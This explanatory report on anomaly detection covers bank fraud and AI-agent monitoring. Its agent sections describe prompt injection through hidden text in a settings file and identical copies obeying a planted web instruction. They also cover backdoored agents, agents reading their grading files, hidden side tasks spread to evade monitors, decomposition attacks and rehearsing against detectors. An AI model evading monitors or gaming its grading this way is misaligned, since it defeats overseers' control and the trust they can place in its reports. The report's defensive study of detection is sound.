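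Suppose a nurse sends money to her family abroad every time she logs in, and only 0.1% of customers' actions are such transfers. With a v of 20, the system gives her first transfer a probability of 0.1%. After four transfers, it gives the next one a probability of 17%. The system adapts within weeks, but only if the bank lets the payments through. If the bank blocks the first one and she gives up, her record stays empty and her next attempt will look just as unusual.

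An average false alarm rate can hide this burden. If 5% of customers have unusual habits and the detector wrongly flags 10% of their sessions but only 0.5% of everyone else's, the overall false alarm rate is about 1%. A bank would have to measure the rate separately for different groups of customers to find the problem.

*PANTHER*'s merchant screening allows for people with varied habits, but only once they have enough history to show how varied those habits are. *ProvAgent* (2026), a system for investigating attacks on computer networks, uses a language model to compare a suspicious item with harmless peers. The prompt requires the behaviour to look anomalous in itself as well as differ from that of peers. This is a sensible rule for people too, although it replaces a statistical judgement of what is odd with the model's own.

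### What counts as normal for an agent

A monitor can compare an AI agent's session with several kinds of earlier sessions. "Deployment" here means a particular model together with its software, settings and standing instructions.

| Baseline | Example of something it could flag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same user | Someone who has only asked for travel bookings asks for payroll files | One person may give an agent very different tasks |
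| The same type of task | An agent processing an invoice reads the staff directory | A legitimate new way of doing the task looks wrong |
| The same tool permissions | An agent makes 30 payments when others with a payment tool make one or two | Agents with the same tools may do different jobs |
| The same deployment | One copy takes twice as many steps as the others | A new model or setting makes the baseline obsolete |

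An agent's behaviour clearly varies with the type of task. *AgentSpy* (2026) records the commands an agent runs, the files it touches and the computers it contacts. These records distinguished runs of different tasks in 92.2% of comparisons. If a baseline mixed all the tasks together, a much wider range of behaviour would have to count as normal.

An agent's behaviour can also help identify its deployment. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 sessions in which agents tried to fix software. They summarised each deployment's behaviour as a profile of eight numbers, such as the share of actions spent reading files or running tests. They then split the software projects into two halves and tried to match each deployment's profiles across the halves. Among 111 deployments, the closest match was correct 85.1% of the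 time, compared with 0.9% for guessing. Differences between tasks, which they did not fully control for, may explain some of this accuracy. Each profile also averaged many sessions, and a single session would be much harder to identify.

These results support comparing an agent's behaviour with behaviour from the same deployment on the same type of task. But a company with five deployments and 40 types of task would need 200 baselines, many with almost no data. Shrinkage could help here too, by pulling each sparse baseline towards the average for its deployment.

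Some monitors need no history. A monitor that compares an agent's latest action with the user's instructions can work from the first session. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) divides detectors into those that learn what is normal from past runs and those that look for telltale patterns within the current run, such as an agent stuck in a loop.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* allows a rough comparison of these approaches on the same airline and retail customer service tasks. A detector of repeated cycles identified failed runs with an AUC of 67.0%, and counting steps reached 71.6%. A baseline built from successful runs reached 78.7%, so the history helped modestly.

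That baseline used the agent's internal calculations. The system measured how far each step was from the average step in a successful run, and scored the whole run by the step farthest from that average. It remained stable when the researchers cut the number of successful runs from 21 to five. But even five can be hard to find for an agent that mostly fails, and only one family of models succeeded often enough on these tasks to supply a baseline.

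### Learning from normal runs alone

Researchers who train detectors only on normal runs have reported very different results. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested one such detector on two multi-agent systems. It was right 96.5% of the time on a stock market assistant and 89.6% on a research and writing assistant. The published results imply a larger difference in false alarms, with the detector flagging about 3% of normal runs on the first system and 24% (12 of 49) on the second.

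*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detection methods on teams of agents solving puzzles. The best method trained only on normal actions had an AUC of 70%, compared with 88% for the best one trained on labelled errors. General-purpose language models given no examples did little better than chance, at 54% to 60%.

The labels probably explain much of the difference. Pathak and colleagues counted a run as a failure if any agent or tool ran more than once, and they gave the detector the number of steps and the number of distinct steps. To some extent, the detector only had to relearn the labelling rule. The failures it missed were mostly short runs that took a wrong path without repeating anything. In *MAADBench*, a wrong action could be a well-written answer with an arithmetic mistake, which looks normal unless the detector checks the calculation.

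Both studies concern agents that fail by accident. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, looked for manipulated runs as well, using a baseline for each type of task:

1. The system reads the tool calls from normal runs and works out which tools come before others and which can swap places.
2. It splits each run into short sequences that follow this order.
3. A language model summarises the conditions for each sequence. In a clinic, for example, knee or arm pain leads to an orthopaedic referral.
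4. The system flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar sequence or breaks one of the conditions.

With the best language model for each setting, *TraceAegis* caught 96% of abnormal runs by a clinic agent and 93% of those by a purchasing agent. The published figures imply false alarm rates of about 3% and 6%. Without the baseline, the same models caught 78% and 49%, with false alarm rates of about 5% and 2%.

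Liu and colleagues also tried *TraceAegis* at a technology company, where an internal team staged attacks on an agent that looks for security flaws. The system caught 132 of 140 altered sequences. In one attack, hidden text in a settings file made the agent write its report before it had tested the code. The attack also replaced a link to legitimate code with a script that opened an outside connection. *TraceAegis* detected both changes. Because all 140 cases were attacks, the test did not measure how often the system would flag an engineer's legitimate change to the workflow.

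A baseline of successful runs can also contain unwanted behaviour. *AgentSpy* found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of runs that passed every test, and in 7% the agent had read the files used to grade it. A detector trained on those runs would learn to accept both. The same problem can arise when a customer's baseline includes an intruder's activity.

### When a model update changes every baseline

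When a company updates the model behind its agents, they can all change behaviour on the same day, whereas a bank's customers change their habits at different times. Badertdinov and Golubev found that agents averaged 24.4 actions per task with GPT-5.4 and 12.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. Judged by the old baseline, an ordinary session with the new model would look unusually short, and a hijacked session with ten extra actions would look normal.

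Changes in settings or software can have similar effects. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to extra high increased its average number of actions from 24.2 to 43.4. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with a built-in editing tool in one software environment and 92% in another. A baseline therefore has to record the whole deployment as well as the model's name.

A detector trained on one model may not work on another. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) tested detectors for backdoors, which are hidden flaws that make an agent misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. Detectors trained on one of six models were right 92.7% of the time on that model but only 49.2% of the time on the others, which is no better than guessing. Features based on timing often transferred worst, though the providers' hardware may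 have caused some of the differences. Features based on the order of actions were more stable.

Training one detector on all six models raised accuracy to 89.8%. Adding the identity of the model behind each run as an input raised it to 90.6%, a difference of about two runs in 240. Both versions were trained on all six models, so neither result shows how accurate the detector would be on a new one. The backdoors were also artificial, and Sanna kept only runs in which they visibly changed the agent's behaviour.

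Companies may not know when a model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Small changes are harder to interpret. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and treats this as a sign of a silent change. Chance could also explain it, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, as summarised in the paper on disposition drift, found that an unchanged model gave inconsistent answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. A company has to measure this ordinary variation before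 it can recognise an update from behaviour alone.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict response to a known update. The company suspends the agent, discards the old baseline and builds a new one before allowing the agent back to work. This prevents the monitor from using an obsolete baseline, but the agent would be out of use for months if the new one took that long to build.

A new agent usually won't lack a history for long, because agents can supply data much faster than people. A company with 10,000 identical copies, each handling 20 sessions a day, records 200,000 sessions a day. Sanna recommends 200 runs per model for training, half of them harmless, and this company would have the harmless half in under a minute. The other half would take longer because those runs must contain attacks, which the company would probably need to stage. The company can also run a new version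 of the agent on last month's tasks before releasing it, which a bank can't do with a new customer.

Identical copies also make shared data more informative. People differ, so a bank should let a customer's own record outweigh the population's fairly soon. If copies of an agent differ only in their tasks and users, the combined record of all the copies doing a task is a good guide to any one of them, and the equivalent of v can be large. A new copy then has a usable baseline as soon as it starts work.

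But identical copies also share weaknesses. If a popular web page contains a hidden instruction, thousands of copies may obey it on the same day, and each will look normal compared with the others.

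## Adversaries who imitate normal behaviour

A criminal who knows or guesses what a bank's baseline contains can try to match it by making their actions resemble normal trajectories. Wagner and Soto (2002) named this kind of imitation a "mimicry attack" in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* and showed that it could defeat a published intrusion detector.

A harmful session can also look normal without any imitation:

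| Why the session looks normal | Example |
|---|---|
| Imitation | A thief learns that the victim lives in Leeds and connects through a computer there |
| Luck | The thief happens to live in Leeds |
| Patience | The thief waits for payday, when the victim often makes large transfers |
| The victim's own behaviour | A scam victim in Leeds makes the payment on her own phone |

The cause matters when the bank adds a new check, such as measuring typing. The lucky thief will probably fail it, the imitator will start working on his typing, and the scam victim will still pass. Wagner and Soto think a merely patient attacker is somewhat more dangerous than an impatient one but "still has to get lucky", because a suitable moment may never come.

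### Imitation in practice

Criminals can buy what they need to imitate someone. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2020) studies an invitation-only Russian market that offered profiles of more than 260,000 internet users. Malware on the victims' computers collected their passwords, cookies and details of their devices and behaviour, and kept the profiles up to date. The market also supplied software that reproduced the victim's browser. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023), which examines sales on the same kind of market, describes the profiles as a way to get past login checks that ask for extra proof only when something looks unfamiliar.

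Such a market makes a familiar device weaker evidence against a takeover. In the earlier example, a familiar device cut the odds of a takeover to about a tenth. If half of all thieves could present one, it would only halve the odds.

Some imitation copies human behaviour in general rather than one person's. *New Android Malware Herodotus Mimics Human Behaviour to Evade Detection* (2025), from the security company ThreatFabric, describes malware that lets a criminal control a victim's phone. Similar programs fill in a whole text field at once, which looks mechanical. Herodotus can enter one character at a time, with random pauses of 0.3 to 3 seconds. If the pauses are spread evenly over that range, an eight-digit account number takes about 12 seconds, which is slow for most people. ThreatFabric expects this to get past simple timing checks but not a model of the individual customer's typing.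 It gives no detection rates for either.

Attackers also seem to match their victims' locations. The rule that Shah and colleagues used on hijacked office accounts detected no attacker logins in 60 of the 713 accounts it could assess. The team examined ten of the 60, and in six the attackers had logged in only from states the owner also used, which the team calls likely evasion.

Six out of ten is a high proportion partly because of how the rule works. It checks location and device, so any account it missed completely had to have logins that looked familiar in one of these ways. If the same proportion held for all 60, attackers would have matched the owner's location throughout in about 36 accounts, or 5% of the 713. Some of them may have done so by chance. Barracuda's software had flagged all ten accounts on other evidence, so a familiar location was not enough to hide the attack.

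An experiment with decoy accounts better separates imitation from luck. For *What Happens After You Are Pwnd* (2016), Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini created 100 Gmail accounts for invented employees and leaked the passwords to criminals. Some leaks also included where the supposed owner lived. Luck should affect accounts with and without this information equally.

On websites where people post stolen passwords, logins came from closer to the advertised location when the leak included one. The median login came from 939 km away from the centre of the advertised area when the leak gave an American location, compared with 7,900 km when it gave no location. For British locations, the distances were 1,400 km with a location and 1,784 km without. On underground forums, the differences were not statistically significant. Criminals who got the passwords through malware made 56 of their 57 logins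 through Tor, a network that hides the user's location.

The matching was crude. The British median of 1,400 km is about the distance from London to Rome, so at least half of those logins came from outside the United Kingdom. Google had turned off its suspicious-login filter for these accounts, and Onaolapo and colleagues say it would otherwise have blocked most of the visitors. An American address may also have attracted criminals who already lived nearby, rather than leading criminals to imitate a local login.

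In the masquerader experiment, the best methods missed about 70% of the stand-in intruders' blocks at a false alarm rate of 1%, even though the intruders weren't imitating anyone. This suggests that a criminal who had studied the target's habits would be even harder to detect by habit. But the test was already hard because the stand-ins had no harmful goal that could give them away. A criminal would have to do something harmful.

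### A limit on every detector

There is a mathematical limit on how well any detector can do against imitation. A detector in effect chooses a set of trajectories to flag. The total variation distance is the largest amount by which the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate, whatever set the detector chooses. It is 0 if harmful and normal trajectories follow the same pattern exactly, and 1 if they never overlap. It follows that:

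detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + total variation distance

If the bank accepts a 1% false alarm rate and the distance is 0.05, no detector can catch more than 6% of the harmful trajectories, even with a larger model or more training data.

The invented figures below produce a distance of 0.05.

| What happens in the session | Share of honest sessions | Share of harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|
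| Pays a saved payee | 70% | 65% |
| Adds a payee and pays | 25% | 28% |
| Raises the limit, adds a payee and pays | 5% | 7% |

Flagging the last two rows catches 35% of harmful sessions and 30% of honest ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. No other choice of rows gives a larger gap. To keep false alarms to 1%, the bank could flag a random fifth of the sessions in the last row, but it would then catch only 1.4% of harmful sessions. A real detector may therefore fall well short of the 6% limit. The bank could reach that limit if the distance came instead from, for example, 5% of thieves making an obvious mistake that no honest customer makes.

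The same mathematics appears in several fields. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) studies a sender who hides a faint radio signal in noise from a listening "warden". For the warden's best test, the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to 1 minus the distance. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies the distance to detectors of AI-written text. By its formula, a distance of 0.05 allows an AUC of at most 54.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

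### How small differences accumulate

A longer trajectory gives an imitator more chances to differ from normal. To calculate the effect, statisticians use relative entropy. For one step, this is the average, over normal behaviour, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the step is in normal trajectories than in harmful ones. Its unit is the nat. If the steps are independent, their relative entropies add up, and Pinsker's inequality turns the sum into a ceiling on the distance:

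total variation distance ≤ √(relative entropy / 2)

With a difference of 0.001 nats per step, the ceilings are:

| Steps | Relative entropy | Distance at most | Detection rate at most, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.71 | 72% |

So even after 100 steps, the best detector would miss at least three-quarters of these trajectories.

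Pinsker's inequality gives an upper limit on the combined distance, but there is also a lower limit. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* prompted discussion of detectors that have many samples, and *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that the distance approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. By its formula, about 2,400 independent sessions with a distance of 0.05 each have a combined distance of at least 0.9. A customer who logs in 200 times a year would need 12 years to produce that many sessions, but a large group of AI agents could do so in minutes. The detector would also have to know that all the sessions belonged to the same adversary.

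Bash and colleagues show that halving the power of a weak radio signal cuts the relative entropy of each transmission to about a quarter. The sender can then transmit four times as often for the same risk of detection, but sends only twice as much power in total. If fraud worked in the same way, a thief who stayed in an account four times as long could take only twice as much for the same risk. But a thief who needs just one large payment has no reason to spread it out.

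These calculations assume that steps are independent and that the detector has an exact model of how harmful and normal trajectories differ. In practice, steps such as the raised limit and the new payee are related, and banks have few labelled examples of successful imitators from which to build such a model.

A monitor also has to use the extra history well. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several proposed code changes. Only a monitor that kept track of mounting suspicion caught it, while those that were just given more history missed it.

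### Changing what the monitor sees

The limit depends on what the monitor observes, since two kinds of session may be identical in one record and easy to tell apart in another. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove the same limit for monitors that check one step of an agent's work at a time. They conclude that the remedy is to change what the monitor observes rather than train a stronger detector on the same observations.

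Researchers tested attacks in which several agents each produced a piece of a malicious program. When they only split up the attack, an existing prompt injection detector had an AUC of 82% to 84%. When they also made each piece look like ordinary output, the AUC fell to about 50%, and giving the detector all the pieces joined end to end didn't help. A monitor that checked whether the pieces fitted together into a single object separated attacks from harmless work perfectly. But the researchers had built that kind of structure into the attacks, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well the monitor would detect harms without it.

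Hu and Wang also found that a classifier with a high benchmark score may fail when adversaries imitate normal behaviour. On one collection of agent sessions, a classifier that used only session length had an AUC of 94.0%, but it did no better than chance when the harmful sessions were as long as the harmless ones.

### What imitation cannot remove

An imitator can change how he reaches his goal, but he can't skip the steps that make the attack harmful. A thief who copies the victim's device, city and typing still has to move the money to an account from which he can collect it. The Herodotus malware can pause like a person, but its operator still has to enter the details of a money mule's account. An adversary who wants data has to get it to somewhere he can read it.

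Words such as "payment" and "account" were much more prominent in the emails that visitors to the decoy email accounts opened than in the mailboxes as a whole. Onaolapo and colleagues infer from this that the visitors were searching for financial information, though some of the words about bitcoin came from drafts that a blackmailer had left in the accounts.

Several defences rely on the adversary's goal or on things the adversary doesn't control. They may work differently for AI agents, because rehearsing an attack is much easier. A thief who tries a new method on a stolen bank account may lose the account if it fails. Someone who wants to misuse an agent can try again in another session with the same model or, if the developer has released the model, download it and practise in private. An adversary can also rehearse hidden instructions this way before planting them.

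To help detect a thief who imitates a customer's normal behaviour, a bank can check how old the receiving account is, who else has paid into it, and whether money leaves it as soon as it arrives. The thief controls the victim's session but has much less control over this record. However, honest customers often pay new people, and a money mule may have used his account honestly for years. A controlling partner is usually already a saved payee. Some goals also have no recipient to check, such as when a thief only reads emails. At least 82 of the 326 recorded visits to the decoy accounts involved searching for sensitive information.

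This defence carries over well to agents, because a monitor can read the address on every email and the payee on every transfer. An adversary who has practised on the same model still needs an address they control. The defence is weaker against decomposition, where the harm may lie in the answers themselves, which go to the user who asked for them.

**Linking accounts.** An adversary who spreads a task over many accounts can make each one look normal, but the pieces still serve the same goal. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for this connection:

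1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request and its context into a vector and places it in a group with similar requests from other users.
3. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together.
4. The language model decides whether to allow the request.

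The team split each cyberattack across many separate agent conversations and hid these among harmless ones. The table shows how many attacks had at least one request refused.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Linked monitor: attacks caught | Linked monitor: false alarm rate | Ordinary monitor: attacks caught | Ordinary monitor: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 75.0% | 2.72% |
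| 100 | 65.8% | 1.47% | 55% | 1.47% |

The improvement is modest. With 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones, a false alarm rate of 1.47% would interrupt about 400 harmless conversations. Harmful conversations would probably be much rarer than one in 100 in a real service, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

The most interesting result is that attackers' rehearsal can help the defender. Six testers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user names and full knowledge of how it worked. They tended to reuse variants of the same attack under different names, so the monitor flagged more of their requests as related attempts built up across sessions. Longer conversations had a similar effect only at first. Rehearsal helps only if it happens on the defender's own service, because the company has no record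 of practice on a downloaded model.

Brown and colleagues say their system does not solve the problem, because an adversary who works hard enough to disguise the pieces can still get some through. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) raises the more basic objection that one person using many accounts can look the same as many independent users if nothing connects the accounts.

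A decoy is something an honest user has no reason to touch. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) describes an idea from Juels and Rivest, in which a website stores several false passwords, or "honeywords", beside each real one. A thief who steals the database cannot tell which password is real, and any attempt to log in with a false one alerts the website. Knowing how ordinary customers behave doesn't help an imitator avoid these decoys, because it doesn't tell him which passwords are false.

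A thief who gets the real password from the victim never encounters the decoys. The decoys also won't fool a thief who knows the victim's password from another website, and Campobasso and Allodi cite studies in which up to about 90% of people reused passwords or slight variations of them. Adversaries may also recognise a decoy. In 224 of the visits to the decoy email accounts, the visitor logged in and did nothing else, and Onaolapo and colleagues suspect that some experienced criminals had realised the accounts were fake.

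A company could put a false password or customer record in an agent's workspace as a decoy. If every workspace has different decoys, an adversary can't find them by rehearsing elsewhere. But an agent that reads every file in a folder will open the decoy even during an honest task, so the alarm should go off only when the agent tries to use the password or send the record to someone.

**Signals the adversary cannot observe.** It's hard to imitate something you can't see. A thief may know that a bank checks the receiving account without knowing what other banks have reported about it. Keeping the method itself secret is less reliable because, as Wagner and Soto point out, a detector's details will probably leak once many organisations use it. It is safer to assume that the adversary knows the rule and to keep the data it uses out of his reach. That data may not stay out of reach, since the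 market that Campobasso and Allodi studied sold behavioural data as well as passwords. A hidden signal also makes it harder for an honest customer to challenge a mistake.

For agents, a detector can use the model's internal calculations, which an adversary can't see if he uses the model through a website. An adversary who has downloaded the model can see them, and could train a similar detector to practise against. He can also learn something about a detector he can't see from each immediate refusal, and can collect thousands of refusals when rehearsing takes little effort.

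A daily cap on payments, like the one for new customers, also reduces the harm from a perfect imitator. If the cap is £500, a thief needs 40 days to take £20,000, which gives the owner time to notice and the detector more evidence. If each day's session differs from normal by 0.01 nats, the ceiling on the total variation distance rises from 0.07 after one day to 0.45 after 40. As noted earlier, though, a cap still inconveniences honest customers who need to make large payments, and a thief can get round it by using many accounts.

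Limits carry over to agents more easily than habit-based detection does, because an attacker can't give an agent a permission it lacks by rehearsing the attack. An agent that can only read invoices can't pay one, even if a convincing hidden instruction tells it to. But people use agents to avoid approving every step, and an agent with permission to pay invoices up to £500 could still pay a false one for £499. If thousands of identical agents followed the same instruction, each could stay within its own limit while the total loss reached hundreds of thousands of pounds. The company would therefore also need to limit the total that all its agents could send to one recipient.

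## What to do with a suspicion: warnings, delays and refusals

A cap on payments applies to every customer, whether or not the bank suspects anything. Other measures, from an on-screen warning to a refusal, require the bank to decide how much trouble a suspicion justifies. If a bank can only refuse the payment, an 11% chance of a scam is hard to act on, because the bank would turn away about eight honest customers for each victim. The same score is more useful to a bank that can also phone the customer.

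A simple rule compares the two sides. The bank should intervene if:

probability of harm × loss averted > cost of intervening

The loss averted is the amount at risk multiplied by the share of victims the response would stop. The drawbacks include the staff time it takes and the trouble it causes honest customers.

Suppose a warning stops a fifth of victims and a call from a trained investigator stops half. For the £4,800 payment in the "safe account" example, at the 11% probability calculated earlier, the warning is worth 0.11 × £4,800 × 0.2, or about £106, and the call is worth 0.11 × £4,800 × 0.5, or £264. The bank should choose the call if it costs less than £158 more than the warning.

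These values fall quickly with the probability:

| Evidence | Probability of a scam | Value of a warning | Value of a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active phone call, raised limit and new payee, treated as independent | 11% | £106 | £264 |
| The same signs, allowing for overlap | 1.9% | £18 | £44 |
| Active phone call only | 0.12% | £1.20 | £3 |

If the investigator's call costs £15, it is worth making in the first two rows but not the third. A bank that ignored the overlap between signs would overvalue the call sixfold.

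### Testing warnings

The least certain number in the rule is usually the share of victims a response would stop. *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) estimated the effect of warnings in an online experiment. UK adults using an imitation banking app were asked to pay for a kitchen, a second-hand laptop and overdue tax, and one of the three requests was a scam with telltale signs. The team randomly assigned people to different versions of the app and rewarded them for making the genuine payments and avoiding the scam.

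| Version of the app | Paid the fraudster | Genuine payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Ordinary warnings, with prominent buttons to cancel or postpone | 10% | 43% |
| Warnings mainly for risky payments | No significant change | 65% |
| Warnings mainly for risky payments, with the buttons | 4% | 50% |

Messages about the money people could lose were much less effective. When added to the ordinary app, they cut fraudulent payments by only 18%, and the effect disappeared when the scam was the third task. They had no effect on the fake tax demand, possibly because people feared prosecution more than losing money.

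The best version of the buttons cut fraudulent payments by 81%, but it also cut genuine ones by 12%. If the same proportions held in practice, a bank that showed the buttons on 100 payments, each with an 11% chance of fraud, would stop about nine scams and 11 honest payments. If it showed them to everyone and one payment in 20,000 was a scam, it would stop about 3,000 honest payments for each scam it stopped, though some of those customers would pay later.

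Neither proportion is likely to hold in a real bank. Participants knew that some requests might be fraudulent, which probably explains why they made only 57% of the genuine payments even in the ordinary app. Akesson and colleagues think this exaggerates the harm to genuine payments. The benefit may be exaggerated too, because the simulated risk score apparently never missed a scam (though it sometimes flagged genuine payments) and no participant had a criminal on the phone telling them which button to press. Only 8,958 of the 15,888 people recruited completed all three tasks.

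Axiom Economics also recommends warning customers mainly about risky payments, because people who see a warning every time learn to tap past it. It cites this experiment in support, so its advice is not independent evidence, and it says there is less research on whether such measures work in real settings. It adds that by the payment stage some people have committed themselves and want to finish the transaction quickly. A warning on the marketplace or messaging app might reach them sooner, but the bank doesn't control those services.

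### Customers who have been told what to say

*The Psychology of Scams*, a report by the British consumer group Which?, describes interviews conducted in 2022 with 20 scam victims. It identifies two main tactics scammers use to get people to pay, which are creating urgency and coaching them past the bank's warnings and other checks. Everyone interviewed had lost money, so the study can't show how often warnings succeed.

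Coaching makes a customer's answers much less informative. Suppose 95% of honest customers give an ordinary reason for a payment, such as a new kitchen, and 80% of coached victims do too. An ordinary reason then lowers the probability of a scam only from 11% to about 9.5%. If the bank approved every payment with an ordinary reason, it would let through 80% of the coached victims' payments.

Giving the customer information may work better than asking her questions. The bank could tell the woman in the example that the receiving account opened last week and that no bank moves customers' money to a "safe account". It could also get her to end the call and ring the number on her card, since the criminal can't coach her once he is off the line.

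Contact with the right person can end a deception when warnings fail to. One woman interviewed by Which? was caring for her father when a scammer posing as her daughter messaged from a "new phone" to ask for money. She sent £2,200 and realised what had happened only when the scammer asked for another £3,100. Another kept meaning to phone her sister about an investment the sister seemed to be recommending. She found out when they met several weeks later that a scammer had been sending the messages. Speaking to the daughter or the sister before paying would probably have exposed both scams, but a delay of a few days might not have been enough in the second case.

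Branch staff can talk to customers in person, and a British scheme called the Banking Protocol trains them to spot signs of fraud and call the police. They made 12,034 emergency calls under the scheme in 2025, which UK Finance credits with saving customers £58.8m, or about £4,900 a call. Nobody can know how many of those customers would otherwise have paid, but the figure suggests that an expensive response can be worthwhile when staff use it selectively.

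### Holding a payment for up to four days

British banks normally have to get a payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to hold a suspicious one for longer. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) set these terms:

- The customer authorised the payment, it is in sterling and within the UK, and the recipient did not initiate it.
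- The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that the order followed fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. It must establish these grounds by the end of the business day after it received the order.
- It may hold the payment only while it contacts the customer or another relevant party, such as the police, to decide whether to pay.
- The hold can last no longer than necessary, and must finish by the end of the fourth business day after the bank received the order.
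- By the end of the next business day, the bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from them, unless telling them would be unlawful.
- The bank is liable for any charges or interest the customer has to pay because of the delay, even if it never makes the payment.

If the woman ordered her payment at 14:11 on a Monday, the bank would have until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds and notify her, and until the end of Friday to pay or refuse. This power to delay payment was still in force in August 2026, according to the current text of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017).

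The rule sets no minimum probability. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) describes reasonable grounds as more than speculation but less than knowledge, with an objective factual basis. It also distinguishes unusual payments from suspicious ones. Many customers have erratic habits for good reasons, so an unusual payment justifies an enquiry but not necessarily a hold. A raised limit and a new payee might therefore not be enough to justify a hold, whereas an earlier victim's report about the receiving account would be much stronger evidence.

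A hold removes the urgency that many scammers rely on, but the customer may still believe the scammer's story when the hold ends. Firms that responded to the Financial Conduct Authority's consultation warned that a customer whose payment is refused may pay through another bank. The regulator therefore confirmed that a bank may use the delay to try to dissuade the customer. The decision rule can't count every blocked payment as a loss averted.

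Holding a payment can also cost the customer more than the bank has to reimburse. The bank is liable for a late-payment fee but not, for example, for the profit the customer missed on an investment, so a bank that counted only its own costs would hold too many payments.

### Making banks pay for the loss

Before October 2024, many banks followed a voluntary code on refunding victims of APP fraud. A bank that refunded few victims had less financial reason to stop their payments. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The requirement covers consumers, very small businesses and charities that pay a UK account through Faster Payments or CHAPS, the country's systems for near-instant and high-value transfers. Victims have 13 months to claim. A firm can deduct up to £100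 and can reject a claim if the victim was not careful enough, but it must make allowances for vulnerable people.

If the bank deducts £100 from the refund on the £4,800 payment, the sending and receiving banks each pay £2,350, so the investigator's call saves the sending bank about £129 on average. That is far more than a bank would save if it never refunded anyone, but only about half of the £264 that the call is worth overall. Paying the other half of the refund also gives the receiving bank a reason to look for money mules.

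### Did fraud fall?

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned and published in July, found that the value of scams sent through Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the first year of mandatory refunds than in 2023, equivalent to £73m a year. The share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

The policy applied to every firm at once, leaving no control group, so Frontier Economics compared firms with different incentives. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their transactions cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Firms also said in interviews that the policy had led them to strengthen their controls. Frontier Economics concluded that refunds drove the fall "at least partially".

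That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison between firms is weaker than it looks. Firms with exceptionally high fraud in one period often improve in the next without any policy, because part of the high figure was bad luck. Some of the fall could also be due to the power to hold payments, which began only 23 days after the refunds and which Frontier Economics left outside the scope of the evaluation.

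The Payment Systems Regulator goes further and attributes the whole £73m fall to the policy. The estimated net benefit of £17m to £29m a year depends on this, because it is the £73m minus £44m to £56m in extra costs to firms. If the policy caused less than 60% of the fall, even the lower cost estimate would exceed the benefit. The benefit could also be larger than estimated, because fraud might have grown without the policy and the calculation leaves out the distress that victims were spared.

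The finding seems to contradict UK Finance, which reported that APP losses rose 19% in 2025. The two organisations measured different things:

| | Frontier Economics | UK Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Periods compared | The year from October 2024 with 2023 | 2025 with 2024 |
| Payments | Consumers' Faster Payments within the UK | All APP fraud, including payments by businesses and payments abroad |
| Date of a scam | When the victim paid | When the bank closed the case |
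| Scams reported late | Excluded after six months | Included |

The dates matter most for investment scams, which victims take up to 18 months on average to report, according to the claims firm Refundee. Many of the cases that banks closed in 2025 therefore began before the refund rules took effect. Investment scams account for about £63m of the £92m increase in UK Finance's total.

The change in losses also depends on the starting year. Excluding investment scams, UK Finance's total was about £352m in 2023, £326m in 2024 and £355m in 2025. Losses in 2025 were 9% higher than in 2024 but only 1% higher than in 2023, the year that Frontier Economics used. Consumers' losses on payments sent abroad, which the refund rules don't cover, also rose by about £39m between 2023 and 2025. Some criminals may have switched to these payments because banks had made domestic ones harder.

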